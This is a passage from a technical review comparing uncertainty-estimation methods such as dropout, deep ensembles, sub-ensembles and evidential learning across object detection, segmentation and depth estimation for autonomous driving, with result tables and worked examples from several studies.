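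Feng and colleagues conclude that dropout and ensembles do not justify the extra computation they require. Ensembles raised mAP slightly but hardly changed the uncertainty scores, and dropout made most results worse. The researchers suggest that training on 70,000 images left little model uncertainty to measure.

The matching rule may also help explain why the ensembles' box NLL was nearly the same as that of a single network with a variance head. It grouped only boxes with an IoU of about 0.9 or more, so the spread within each group had to be small.

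The conclusion is weaker for unfamiliar scenes. When Feng and colleagues tested the variance-head network on the Lyft driving dataset, its mAP for cars and people fell from 41.1 to 6.0 per cent, yet the box uncertainty scores changed little for most methods. They suspect this was because they scored only well-placed boxes, which excluded objects that the detectors missed or placed badly. Model uncertainty should matter most for these objects.

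### Four methods on six datasets

Five years later, Hofstätter obtained a similar result with YOLO11n. He trained each method separately on Cityscapes and on KITTI, which mostly show clear weather, and then tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, RainCityscapes, BDD100K and nuImages. He used four measures of detection accuracy and speed and four measures of uncertainty.

The simplest method used the unmodified detector and defined uncertainty as one minus the highest class score. The second was a sub-ensemble with three classification heads on a shared trunk. The third ran one classification head 15 times with DropBlock, a form of dropout that switches off patches of the feature map. The fourth added an evidential output. All four estimated uncertainty only about the label.

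The table shows averages over the four test datasets for models trained on Cityscapes. "False positives" is the share of wrong detections that remain when the uncertainty threshold keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones.

| Method | mAP | Minimum uncertainty error | AUROC, errors | False positives | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence | 27.8% | 0.178 | 0.901 | 50.9% | 715 |
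| Sub-ensemble, 3 heads | 26.4% | 0.245 | 0.827 | 74.0% | 518 |
| DropBlock, 15 runs | 27.3% | 0.244 | 0.824 | 71.9% | 213 |
| Evidential output | 27.8% | 0.180 | 0.897 | 52.9% | 718 |

The simplest method scored best on all four uncertainty measures and every test dataset, whether it was trained on Cityscapes or KITTI. Its lead over the evidential method was small but consistent. Without a graphics card, the simplest method processed 21 images per second and DropBlock processed 7.

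Differences in the uncertainty formulas may explain much of the gap. YOLO scores each class separately by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to the class's raw score z, so all the scores can be low if no class fits. Hofstätter used these scores for the simplest method and the evidential method, but used softmax entropy for the sub-ensemble and DropBlock.

Suppose one box has a raw score of 2 for "car" and −6 for every other class, and another has −2 for "car" and −10 for every other class. The differences between the scores are the same, so softmax gives both boxes the same probabilities and the same entropy. The sigmoid scores for "car" are 0.88 and 0.12, so the simplest method, which subtracts the score from 1, gives the first box an uncertainty of 0.12 and the second 0.88. Softmax entropy discards information about whether the box contains an object at all, and this information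 separates many correct detections from false ones.

The results fit this explanation, since both methods based on sigmoid scores had an AUROC of about 0.90 and both methods based on softmax had about 0.83. A fair test would apply the same formula to all four methods. Without that test, the thesis shows that confidence is a strong baseline for YOLO, but not that sub-ensembles or dropout are poor methods for detection.

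Hofstätter describes the unmodified detector as well calibrated, but his uncertainty measures depend only on the order of the detections. He also notes that his tests changed weather and location without adding new kinds of object, so they may have emphasised data uncertainty over the model uncertainty that ensembles and dropout are meant to capture.

### Three ways of randomising a detector

Dropout is one way to make a network's outputs vary between runs. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, April 2026) compares it with DropBlock and stochastic depth. DropBlock removes whole patches of a feature map because neighbouring positions hold similar information, so removing single units has little effect.

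Stochastic depth skips entire blocks of layers. It works in networks where each block adds a correction to its input:

x_out = x_in + b F(x_in)

Here F is the block's calculation, and b is randomly 0 or 1. When b is 0, the input passes through unchanged, so the network's depth varies from run to run.

The researchers tested the three methods on YOLOv8x and on RT-DETRx, a transformer-based detector. For each combination of method and detector, they selected the setting with the best balance between mAP and ranking score. The ranking score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of detections removed, starting with the most uncertain.

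| Detector and method | mAP | ECE | Ranking score | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x, dropout | 50.5% | 0.060 | 0.668 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8x, DropBlock | 47.3% | 0.063 | 0.771 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8x, stochastic depth | 49.6% | 0.035 | 0.778 | 0.20 |
| RT-DETRx, dropout | 48.4% | 0.088 | 0.726 | 0.50 |
| RT-DETRx, DropBlock | 42.0% | 0.077 | 0.813 | 0.50 |
| RT-DETRx, stochastic depth | 46.3% | 0.073 | 0.784 | 0.50 |

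Dropout had the highest mAP on both detectors, RT-DETRx and the older Faster R-CNN. On RT-DETRx, stochastic depth had the best calibration. DropBlock ranked errors best on that detector, but its mAP was more than 6 percentage points lower than dropout's. On Faster R-CNN, stochastic depth had the worst calibration of the three methods. The best method therefore depended on both the detector and the measure, even though the task and images were the same.

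Part of stochastic depth's lead on YOLOv8x may come from its higher minimum confidence. Müller and colleagues found that this setting had the strongest influence on the balance between mAP and ranking. A higher minimum removes low-confidence detections before scoring, which makes the remaining ones easier to rank. The table also has no unmodified detector, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods beats plain confidence, a question raised by Hofstätter's results.

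The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. Many show people and vehicles, but others show animals, food and household objects. On unusual images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, mAP fell sharply while average uncertainty rose only slightly with all three methods.

### Full ensembles on modern detectors

There is less evidence on full deep ensembles for detection than for segmentation or steering. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Miller's group in which ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates than dropout on two older detectors, also on COCO images. Hofstätter used separate heads on a shared trunk rather than a full ensemble, and Müller and colleagues did not include an ensemble. MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset covered in the next section, adds some detection results.

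Mielke compared an ensemble of 20 YOLOv8n networks, each trained separately from random starting weights, with dropout in three parts of the network. He tested them on COCO images with added brightness, noise, blur and pixelation. The ensemble usually measured more model uncertainty than dropout did. Dropout came close only when it was applied in the detection head, the last part of the network, and switched off at least 30 per cent of the units there. Dropout in earlier parts produced too little variation between runs.

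The ensemble's uncertainty estimates began to stabilise at about 15 members and had not fully settled at 20. Researchers usually use five, as Feng and colleagues did. A larger ensemble may therefore be necessary for detection, where some members find no box for an object and leave fewer values for calculating the spread. However, running 20 networks in a vehicle would take a lot of computing power.

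Mielke judged the methods by whether uncertainty rose as the images got worse. He did not measure calibration or how well the uncertainties ranked errors, so higher model uncertainty alone does not show that the ensemble is better. Conformal prediction could use held-out data to correct the size of the boxes' uncertainties, but it cannot add a box for a missed object.

Missed objects also distorted the test. Under the strongest noise, a single network's detections fell from 4.88 to 0.08 per image, and the average box diameter almost doubled because it mostly detected large, easy objects. As the noise got stronger, the ensemble's model uncertainty about box position first rose and then fell, so a vehicle relying on this measure would have received a weaker warning when its detector was missing nearly every object.

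## Studies that ran the same methods on several tasks

Separate studies of different tasks also differ in their measures, datasets, ensemble sizes and tuning. A study that runs the same methods on several tasks removes many of these differences, because one team chooses the measures, writes the code and trains the networks. Such studies are the strongest evidence on whether a method that outperforms others on one task also does so on another.

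Most of these studies still use a different network for each task, and calibration error measures something different for a label than for a distance, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared between tasks, not their scores. The main studies also concentrate on segmentation and depth, and none compares methods on steering or traffic signs.

### From synthetic streets to real ones

In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared deep ensembles with dropout on depth completion and segmentation. They trained every network on computer-generated street scenes and tested it on real ones, to imitate the unfamiliar conditions a vehicle meets in use.

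The depth networks trained on 18,930 images from Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset, and then filled the gaps in 1,000 real laser scans from KITTI, which gave a distance for only about 4 per cent of the pixels. The segmentation networks trained on 2,975 images from Synscapes, another synthetic dataset, and then labelled the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

The researchers gave both methods the same number of runs, M, and varied M to see how quickly each method improved. They also trained enough networks to repeat every comparison, including 33 for the depth ensembles and 16 for dropout on depth.

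Ensembles beat dropout on both tasks. On depth completion they ranked errors better throughout, and on segmentation they generally improved faster as M, the number of ensemble members or dropout passes, grew. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble members' random starting weights.

They also concede that careful tuning might let dropout match ensembles on individual tasks. Dropout requires decisions that an ensemble does not, such as where to put the dropout layers. The depth network had seven of these layers and the segmentation network had four, so the dropout method differed slightly between the two tasks. This may be one reason why the advantage of ensembles carries over more easily across tasks.

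### More runs helped one task and harmed the other

On segmentation, the expected calibration error of both ensembles and dropout fell as M, the number of networks or dropout runs, grew. The ensembles went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident. On depth completion, the ensembles' calibration also improved, but dropout's got worse with every increase in M. Reusing the number of dropout runs chosen on segmentation for depth completion would therefore have made the distance intervals less reliable.

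Gustafsson and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it. It may occur because extra runs tend to lower confidence on both tasks, which helps only if the confidence was too high. Suppose the only classes are "car" and "truck", and one run gives "car" a probability of 0.9 while another gives "truck" 0.7. The average gives "car" 0.6, which is lower than the top probability in either run and therefore an improvement for an overconfident segmentation network.

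A depth network with dropout may already have wide enough intervals after one run, because its variance head learned from errors made with units switched off. Suppose noise in the data causes errors with a variance of 3, and switching off units adds 1. The head learns to output 4, which is correct for a single run. Averaging many runs removes most of the added error, so the error variance falls to about 3. But the usual formula adds the variance between runs to the head's output, so the predicted variance rises to 5, and the intervals are about 29 per cent too wide. The move from synthetic to real images also changed the errors, so it is uncertain how much of the reversal this double counting explains.

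### The same heavy weather for segmentation and depth

In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested how bad weather affects the ranking of the methods. The MUAD (Multiple Uncertainties for Autonomous Driving) dataset contains 10,413 computer-generated street images labelled for segmentation, depth and detection. The 3,420 training images show only normal weather and leave out nine classes, including cows, bicycles and rubbish bags. The test images add bad weather (moderate or heavy rain, fog or snow), unknown objects, or both.

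In normal weather, ensembles did better than dropout or about as well on both tasks. With SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network, the calibration error was 0.0115 for the ensemble and 0.0119 for dropout. On depth, the ensemble was much better at ranking errors in metres, with a sparsification error of 0.29 against 0.63 for dropout, but the two methods ranked relative errors almost equally well.

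The table shows the results in heavy weather without unknown objects. The single network is an ordinary softmax network for segmentation and a network with a variance head for depth. AUSE is the sparsification error, and lower is better.

| Task and measure | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SegFormer: mean IoU | 30.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% |
| Segmentation, SegFormer: ECE | 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.317 |
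| Segmentation, DeepLab v3+: mean IoU | 22.5% | 27.7% | 23.9% |
| Segmentation, DeepLab v3+: ECE | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.450 |
| Depth: RMSE | 7.68 m | 6.28 m | 7.50 m |
| Depth: AUSE, metres | 1.740 | 1.382 | 1.182 |
| Depth: AUSE, relative | 0.171 | 0.128 | 0.153 |

With SegFormer, the ensemble was the most accurate method but the worst calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 32 percentage points on average, twice as much as dropout's. Dropout was the best calibrated method with both SegFormer and DeepLab v3+, an older kind of network, and with DeepLab v3+ it was also the most accurate.

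The SegFormer ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network in heavy weather, which is odd because averaging cannot raise confidence above the members' average. The members were probably more overconfident in heavy weather than the single network. If so, chance differences between training runs matter a great deal under a strong shift. The results have no margins of error. In moderate weather, the ensemble was better calibrated than the single network (0.084 against 0.100), though slightly worse than dropout (0.076).

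Heavy weather also changed which method best detected unknown objects. With SegFormer in normal weather, the AUROC was 0.884 for the ensemble and 0.881 for dropout. In heavy weather, it fell to 0.594 for the ensemble, 0.656 for the single network and 0.697 for dropout.

For depth estimation in heavy weather, the ensemble ranked errors measured in metres better than dropout did, and both methods did far better than a random ordering. Dropout ranked relative errors better than the ensemble did, but this means little because both methods did slightly worse than random.

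Adding unknown objects to the heavy weather seemed to reverse the result for relative errors, with an AUSE of 0.151 for the ensemble and 0.314 for dropout. The main cause was the size of dropout's errors rather than how well its uncertainty estimates ranked them. Its average relative error rose from 0.21 to 0.54, but the share of accurate pixels fell only from 66 to 61 per cent, so a small number of pixels must have been very far off. Dropout still improved more on a random ranking than the ensemble did (0.081 against 0.035).

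The depth comparison was also uneven. The ensemble had three members, dropout was run eight times, and Franchi and colleagues used only the dropout layers already in the depth network.

The object detection experiments compared detectors rather than uncertainty methods. In normal weather, Faster R-CNN had a probability-based detection quality of 16.9 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for Gaussian YOLOv3, which predicts a variance for each box coordinate. Gaussian YOLOv3 also had about half the mean average precision (20.8 against 39.9 per cent), so the gap probably reflects missed and misplaced objects more than poor uncertainty estimates. No one has tested on these images whether the results for ensembles and dropout extend to detection.

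### Networks that do segmentation and depth at once

*A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2025) kept even more of the comparison constant. The study used a joint network with a shared encoder and separate output layers for segmentation and depth, as well as a separate network of the same design for each task. The depth outputs always included a variance head.

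The study compared three methods: dropout, with ten runs and 20 per cent of the units switched off; a sub-ensemble with ten heads; and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The table shows the share of inaccurate Cityscapes pixels that each method flagged as uncertain. A pixel counts as uncertain if its uncertainty exceeds the image's average, and a distance estimate counts as inaccurate if it differs from the true distance by more than a factor of 1.25.

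| Method | Segmentation, separate | Segmentation, joint | Depth, separate | Depth, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 39.5% | 59.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 42.4% | 59.2% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Sub-ensemble | 45.6% | 69.6% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 41.6% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 49.3% |

In the joint network, the sub-ensemble flagged the most segmentation errors and the fewest depth errors. Dropout flagged the most depth errors but no more segmentation errors than the single network. The deep ensemble came second on both tasks.

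On both street scenes and indoor rooms, the sub-ensemble flagged more segmentation errors than the single network but fewer depth errors, whether the tasks were trained separately or together. This may be partly because the variance head learns directly how large the depth errors tend to be, which leaves less for other methods to add. The softmax used for segmentation provides no such estimate. Landgraf and colleagues were surprised by how good the single network's depth uncertainty was.

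Part of the reversal comes from the measure, however, because a method can flag more errors by flagging more pixels. On PAvPU, a combined measure that also takes accurate pixels into account, the ensemble scored highest for depth in the joint network, with 77.3 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for the sub-ensemble and 75.7 per cent for dropout.

The ensemble was also the most accurate method in the joint network, with a mean IoU of 75.5 per cent for segmentation and an RMSE of 7.16 m for depth, compared with 73.8 per cent and 7.54 m for the single network. But the sub-ensemble had the lowest calibration error for segmentation (0.009), followed by the ensemble (0.015), dropout (0.020) and the single network (0.028). The sub-ensemble took 212 milliseconds per image, compared with 743 for the ensemble and 22 for the single network. Landgraf and colleagues prefer the ensemble overall and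 recommend the sub-ensemble as an efficient alternative, advice that suits segmentation better than depth.

Dropout settings also transferred poorly between tasks. Raising the dropout rate from 20 to 50 per cent in the separate networks lowered the segmentation network's mean IoU from 75.9 to 66.2 per cent. The damage was much greater in the depth network, whose RMSE rose from 8.0 to 21.6 m.

### What joint training changed

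Joint training improved the uncertainty estimates for segmentation but not for depth. On Cityscapes, the single network flagged almost 20 percentage points more of its segmentation errors after joint training. Replacing the single network with an ensemble of ten added only about 2 points, with or without joint training.

The joint network was less accurate at segmentation (a mean IoU of 73.8 per cent against 77.2 per cent), so some of its additional errors may have been easy to flag. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the labels it was certain about were also right more often (91.3 per cent against 88.2 per cent).

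The improvement was much smaller on NYUv2, the set of indoor rooms, where the flagged share rose only from 65.1 to 65.9 per cent. Joint training did not always improve calibration. On Cityscapes, it cut the sub-ensemble's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.009 but raised dropout's from 0.007 to 0.020. An earlier paper from the same project, *Efficient Multi-task Uncertainties for Joint Semantic Segmentation and Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), also reports better uncertainty estimates for segmentation and no significant difference for depth.

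Landgraf and colleagues then tested the joint ensemble and the joint single network on Cityscapes images with artificial fog and rain. In the thickest fog, the ensemble flagged about 5 percentage points more errors than the single network on both tasks. In the heaviest rain, it flagged 75.6 per cent of segmentation errors, compared with 67.1 per cent for the single network, but the two flagged almost the same share of depth errors (53.5 and 53.4 per cent respectively). They did not test dropout or sub-ensembles in these conditions.

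The size of the ensemble's lead also depends on the threshold. In clear weather, changing the threshold from the average uncertainty to the median raised the share of depth errors flagged to 83.4 per cent for the ensemble and 83.2 per cent for the single network, reducing the ensemble's lead from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

They recommend just over ten members for both tasks, because the uncertainty estimates hardly improved beyond twelve. The evidence for depth is weaker than it looks, because the published depth curves appear to repeat the segmentation values. In those curves, distances marked as certain are right about 91.5 per cent of the time, but the results table gives 76.3 per cent.

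### What carries over from one task to another

The accuracy of ensembles and their ability to rank errors carry over best across tasks. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a single software library on two quite different tasks, classifying ImageNet photographs and segmenting MUAD street scenes. On both, deep ensembles had the highest accuracy, the best selective prediction and the highest AUROC for detecting unknown inputs.

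The second-best method differed between tasks. Lafage and colleagues also tried two kinds of ensemble that need less computation. MIMO trains one network to process several images at once along partly independent paths, and Packed-Ensembles fits several small networks into one. The table shows the average error rate as the network withholds more predictions, so lower is better.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | MUAD street scenes |
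|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.00% | 0.79% |
| Deep ensemble | 4.44% | 0.63% |
| MIMO | 4.84% | 0.87% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 5.48% | 0.77% |

MIMO was better than a single network on photographs but worse on street scenes, and the reverse was true of Packed-Ensembles. Some of these gaps are small, and the networks differed between the two tasks. Even so, an engineer who could not run a full ensemble would have picked a different substitute for each task.

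Calibration is the least dependable property. Lafage and colleagues found that deep ensembles were worse calibrated than a single network on both tasks. On photographs, temperature scaling removed the difference. On MUAD in normal weather, the calibration error was 1.58 per cent for the ensemble and 0.51 per cent for the single network. The researchers attribute this gap to the random changes made to the training images. Franchi and colleagues, using different networks, had found ensembles slightly better calibrated on the same dataset in the same weather, so the ranking can change even when the task and images stay the same.

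Calibration is even harder to predict under a strong distribution shift. For the joint network, the ensemble was better calibrated than a single network in the thickest fog and the heaviest rain, where its mean IoU was still above 60 per cent. The SegFormer ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network in MUAD's heavy weather, where its mean IoU fell from 70 to 32 per cent. Good calibration in moderately bad weather therefore does not guarantee good calibration in severe weather.

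In comparisons that leave out full ensembles, the best method has differed between tasks. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich tested segmentation with SAM2 and got the best uncertainty estimates on ordinary street images from a sub-ensemble, whereas Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich recommended a variance head for depth with DepthAnythingV2. The segmentation study did not include a variance head, so it could not have reached the same recommendation. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, explains that the variance head's usual loss assumes a continuous quantity such as distance and would make training unstable on class labels.

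Assuming that a method's weakness carries over to other tasks is also risky. Landgraf left test-time augmentation out of the joint comparison because it had done poorly on depth. When Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich later tried it on segmentation, it had the best calibration in rain.

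## How much of the difference the task itself causes

The argument that uncertainty methods do not transfer between driving tasks has three premises:

- The ranking of the methods differs from task to task.
- Researchers measured these rankings in comparable ways.
- The ranking still changes when the task is the only thing that changes.

If all of this is true, the task itself causes at least part of the difference. Different rankings alone could also result from the network, the images, the measure or the amount of tuning.

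No experiment can change only the task. Switching from predicting labels to predicting distances also changes the network's output, its training loss and what counts as an error. Researchers can still keep the images, architecture, number of runs and tuning effort the same, but few have done so.

### Which methods researchers have compared on each task

The published rankings differ across tasks. Dropout had the best calibration on steering in Hubschneider's study, ensembles did best on traffic signs, a variance head did best on depth with DepthAnythingV2, and plain confidence did best on detection with YOLO11n. But these studies used different measures and tested different sets of methods.

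The table shows which pairs of method and task the main comparisons cover. "Gap" means the pair is missing from those comparisons, although someone may have tested it elsewhere. "n/a" means the method does not suit the task's usual output.

| Method | Steering | Signs | Segmentation | Depth | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or plain confidence | n/a | Tested | Tested | n/a | Tested |
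| Variance head | Tested | n/a | Partly | Tested | Tested |
| Dropout | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Deep ensemble | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Sub-ensemble | Partly | Gap | Tested | Tested | Partly |
| Mixture density network | Tested | n/a | n/a | Gap | Gap |
| Evidential deep learning | Gap | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly |
| Test-time augmentation | Gap | Gap | Tested | Tested | Gap |

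Entries are marked "partly" for different reasons. Variance heads work on segmentation only in Kendall and Gal's adapted form. The heads of the steering sub-ensembles were trained on resampled data. On detection, sub-ensembles and evidential learning estimated uncertainty only for the labels. Henne and colleagues tried evidential learning on signs but left out the poor results. Amini and colleagues trained their evidential depth networks on indoor rooms.

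Only dropout and deep ensembles have results on all five tasks, and their ranking is fairly stable across them. Ensembles did better on signs, segmentation and depth completion, and raised far fewer false alarms in steering. The two hardly differed on detection. The main exception is heavy weather in MUAD, where dropout was better calibrated.

Among the methods that need less compute, the best one changes more often from task to task, but these methods also have most of the missing results. On traffic signs, a variance head does not apply and the comparisons did not include test-time augmentation, so neither could rank first.

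### The same task with different images

The ranking of methods can change with the dataset even when the task stays the same. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four methods on image classification, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and European traffic signs. The methods were softmax, dropout, deep ensembles and Flipout, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight. They tested each method with three or four uncertainty formulas, for a total of 15 combinations.

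They assumed that a supervisor, a component that monitors the network, rejects its uncertain predictions. Their score combines the accuracy on accepted inputs, A, with the share of inputs accepted, C:

S = 2AC / (A + C)

The table shows the ranks of some of the combinations, from 1 (best) to 15, averaged over three alarm thresholds and both ordinary and corrupted images.

| Method and uncertainty formula | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
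|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, highest probability | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 9.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Deep ensemble, share of dissenting members | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Flipout, entropy | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

When Weiss and Tonella measured uncertainty as entropy, the ensemble ranked first on CIFAR-10 but below softmax on digits and signs. It ranked first on signs when they instead counted the members that disagreed with the ensemble's label.

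Ranks can make small differences look large. On ordinary sign images, at the most cautious threshold, softmax accepted 74 per cent of signs and labelled 96 per cent of those correctly, while the ensemble with entropy accepted 68 per cent and labelled 99 per cent of those correctly. Softmax scored slightly higher (0.84 against 0.81) because the score gives equal weight to accepting signs and labelling them correctly. An engineer who worries more about wrong labels would prefer the ensemble.

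Too little tuning probably explains Flipout's poor results. Weiss and Tonella replaced ordinary layers with Flipout layers and kept the rest of each network's design. The sign network sometimes failed to learn anything useful in 200 passes through the training data, and using Flipout in only a few layers solved the problem. Weiss and Tonella warn that their results do not show that such Bayesian networks are worse in general.

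Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 10 to 90 per cent on all three datasets. On digits, the rate made little difference up to about 70 per cent, while on CIFAR-10 the uncertainty estimates slowly got worse from about 40 per cent. They recommend 20 to 30 per cent. Landgraf's depth network was far more sensitive to the rate, and its error more than doubled when the rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Experience with dropout rates in classification is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for depth estimation.

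Weiss and Tonella conclude that no method is best for every problem, so they advise developers to compare several on the actual system. Their ten guidelines also recommend always using some form of supervisor, because every one they tested raised the accuracy on accepted inputs. They recommend deep ensembles for developers with enough computing power, and dropout or softmax for others. About 20 dropout runs or ensemble members are enough for most formulas.

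### The same network with different formulas

*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) divides uncertainty methods for segmentation into four components: the network architecture, the procedure that produces the predictions (such as dropout or an ensemble), the formula for each pixel's uncertainty, and the rule for combining these uncertainties into one score per image.

One experiment tested whether the image scores of networks trained on street scenes from the video game GTA5 could separate game images from real Cityscapes images. One rule for computing the score added up the uncertainty of all pixels, and the other used only the most uncertain patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The table shows the AUROC.

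| Method | Total uncertainty, patch | Total uncertainty, whole image | Model uncertainty, patch | Model uncertainty, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.33 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Over the whole image, the choice of method changed AUROC by only 0.04 with total uncertainty, but by 0.43 with model uncertainty. Changing only the pixel rule raised the ensemble's AUROC for total uncertainty from 0.33 to 0.72. The formula had the largest effect. On the most uncertain patch, switching from data uncertainty to model uncertainty raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.29 to 0.91.

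The formula's effect comes partly from the experiment's design. To make the training images ambiguous, Kahl and colleagues randomly gave five common classes, including cars and roads, a second label one time in three. Familiar images therefore had high data uncertainty, so any formula that includes data uncertainty became worse at recognising unfamiliar images. Real street images are less ambiguous, so the choice of formula may matter less on them.

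The methods differed much less when the purpose was to find badly segmented images. *ValUES* reports the average segmentation error as the network withholds more of its uncertain images. On game images, with total uncertainty taken over the whole image, this error ranged from 24.0 per cent for the ensemble to 24.5 per cent for dropout. Switching from the patch rule to the whole-image rule for combining pixel uncertainties lowered the error by about 2.3 percentage points for each of the four methods, so the choice of rule mattered almost five times as much as the choice of method.

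Distribution shift also changed the ranking of the methods. Softmax had the lowest calibration error of the four on game images, at 13.1 per cent compared with 15.1 to 15.6 per cent for the others, but the highest on real images, at 17.2 per cent, while the others hardly changed. The networks, task and formulas were the same in both tests, so the new images must have caused the reversal.

The poor result for dropout may come from where Kahl and colleagues applied it. In the street network, they switched off half of the units at the end of each branch. In a different network for lung scans, they used the same rate after every block of layers. There, dropout's model uncertainty separated malignant nodules from the benign ones the network had trained on with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.89 for the ensemble. On the most uncertain street patches, the gap between dropout and the ensemble was 0.45.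 The images, architecture and dropout placement all differed between the two networks, so it is unclear which of them made dropout fail on streets, but the task was segmentation in both cases.

Kahl and colleagues also dispute the usual view that test-time augmentation measures data uncertainty, which Wang and colleagues had proposed for brain scans. Training with flipped and noisy copies teaches a network to give the same answer for every copy of a familiar image. If the answers differ, the image is probably unfamiliar, and adding it to the training data would remove the disagreement. On this reading, which the AUROC of 0.94 supports, the disagreement reflects model uncertainty. An engineer who ruled out the method on the assumption that it captures only data uncertainty would have missed the best result in the table.

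Ensembles were the most robust method across five uses, and test-time augmentation was often an adequate alternative that needed less computation. The best combination of components still differed between datasets.

### The same weights on two tasks

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) comes closest to changing only the task. It compares semantic segmentation with panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, so two parked cars get different identity numbers. Its network, Mask2Former, can do both tasks with the same weights, which removes the differences in training and architecture that affect almost every other comparison between tasks.

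They also varied the dataset (Cityscapes or VIPER, which is simulated), the backbone that extracts image features (ResNet50, Swin-B or DINOv2) and the uncertainty method (dropout, test-time augmentation and predictions from up to five earlier video frames, alone or combined). With a plain network as the baseline, this made 39 configurations. For each, they used the best of up to 11 uncertainty formulas and two pixel rules, except in the calibration tests, where they used a single formula.

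The task changed which method was best. The plain network was often the best at finding badly segmented images in panoptic segmentation, but not in semantic segmentation. Most uncertainty results were also worse for panoptic segmentation, even relative to the plain network.

Part of this effect comes from accuracy rather than uncertainty. As in object detection, the software has to match objects between runs, and matching mistakes harm panoptic segmentation more. Smith and Ferrie's measure for finding badly segmented images also counts segmentation errors, and they found that its results largely followed segmentation accuracy.

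The stricter definition of a correct pixel also affects calibration. Suppose the network gives 100 pixels a confidence of 0.9 for "car", and 90 of them show cars. For semantic segmentation, these confidences are perfectly calibrated. If the network assigns 10 of those 90 pixels to the wrong car, only 80 are correct for panoptic segmentation, so the same confidences are 10 percentage points too high.

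Datasets and backbones had large effects too. Across all combinations, results ranged from about 100 per cent worse than the plain network, an outlier in panoptic calibration, to about 75 per cent better. No combination of dataset and backbone improved on the plain network consistently. Distribution shift made absolute results much worse, but it changed the methods' relative advantages no more than switching the dataset or backbone did.

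Two of the results need caution. Earlier video frames revealed unknown objects very well, but only because the test added these objects to the current frame and not to the earlier ones. DINOv2 showed no clear advantage, but Smith and Ferrie had trouble training it. Its panoptic quality on Cityscapes was 55.7 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for the much older ResNet50.

The study did not include deep ensembles. Its two tasks are also much more alike than segmentation and steering, so it may understate the effect of a larger change in task. In the other close test, which used a joint network for segmentation and depth, the sub-ensemble ranked first on one task and last on the other.

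The task affects how uncertainty methods rank, partly because it determines which methods can be used at all. But changing the dataset, the backbone or the uncertainty formula can change the ranking just as much. So when separate studies of two tasks get different results, that is weak evidence that the task caused the difference.

### Evidential classification as a test case

Evidential learning has some of the most contradictory results of any method. It was the best at detecting unknown objects in Yu and colleagues' study of top-down maps, but hardly better than chance at flagging errors in the SAM2 study. Both studies are about segmentation, so the task cannot explain this conflict. The way researchers train evidential networks is a more likely cause.

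If m_k is the evidence for class k plus one, and S is the sum of these values, the expected probability is again m_k/S and the model uncertainty is u = K/S. Jürgens and colleagues divide the training losses into two groups. One group calculates the loss of the expected probabilities:

L = −log(m_true / S)

The other averages the loss over all the probabilities that the predicted distribution allows. For the logarithmic loss, this gives the usual loss that Yu and colleagues modified:

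L = ψ(S) − ψ(m_true)

where ψ is the digamma function. The original method by Sensoy and colleagues belongs to this group too, but uses squared errors.

Suppose 80 per cent of the images of a certain kind show a car and 20 per cent show a truck. The table gives the average loss for three possible outputs, all with the correct expected probabilities.

| m for car and truck | Model uncertainty u | Loss of the expected probabilities | Average of the losses |
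|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The loss of the expected probabilities is the same in every row, so training can end at any level of model uncertainty. The average of the losses keeps falling as evidence grows, so training pushes model uncertainty towards zero. Neither loss makes the evidence depend on how many similar images the network has seen, which is what model uncertainty should reflect.

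Jürgens and colleagues saw both problems in a two-class simulation. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, starting from different random weights. With the loss of the expected probabilities, the amount of evidence varied widely between networks. With the average of the losses, the amount of evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

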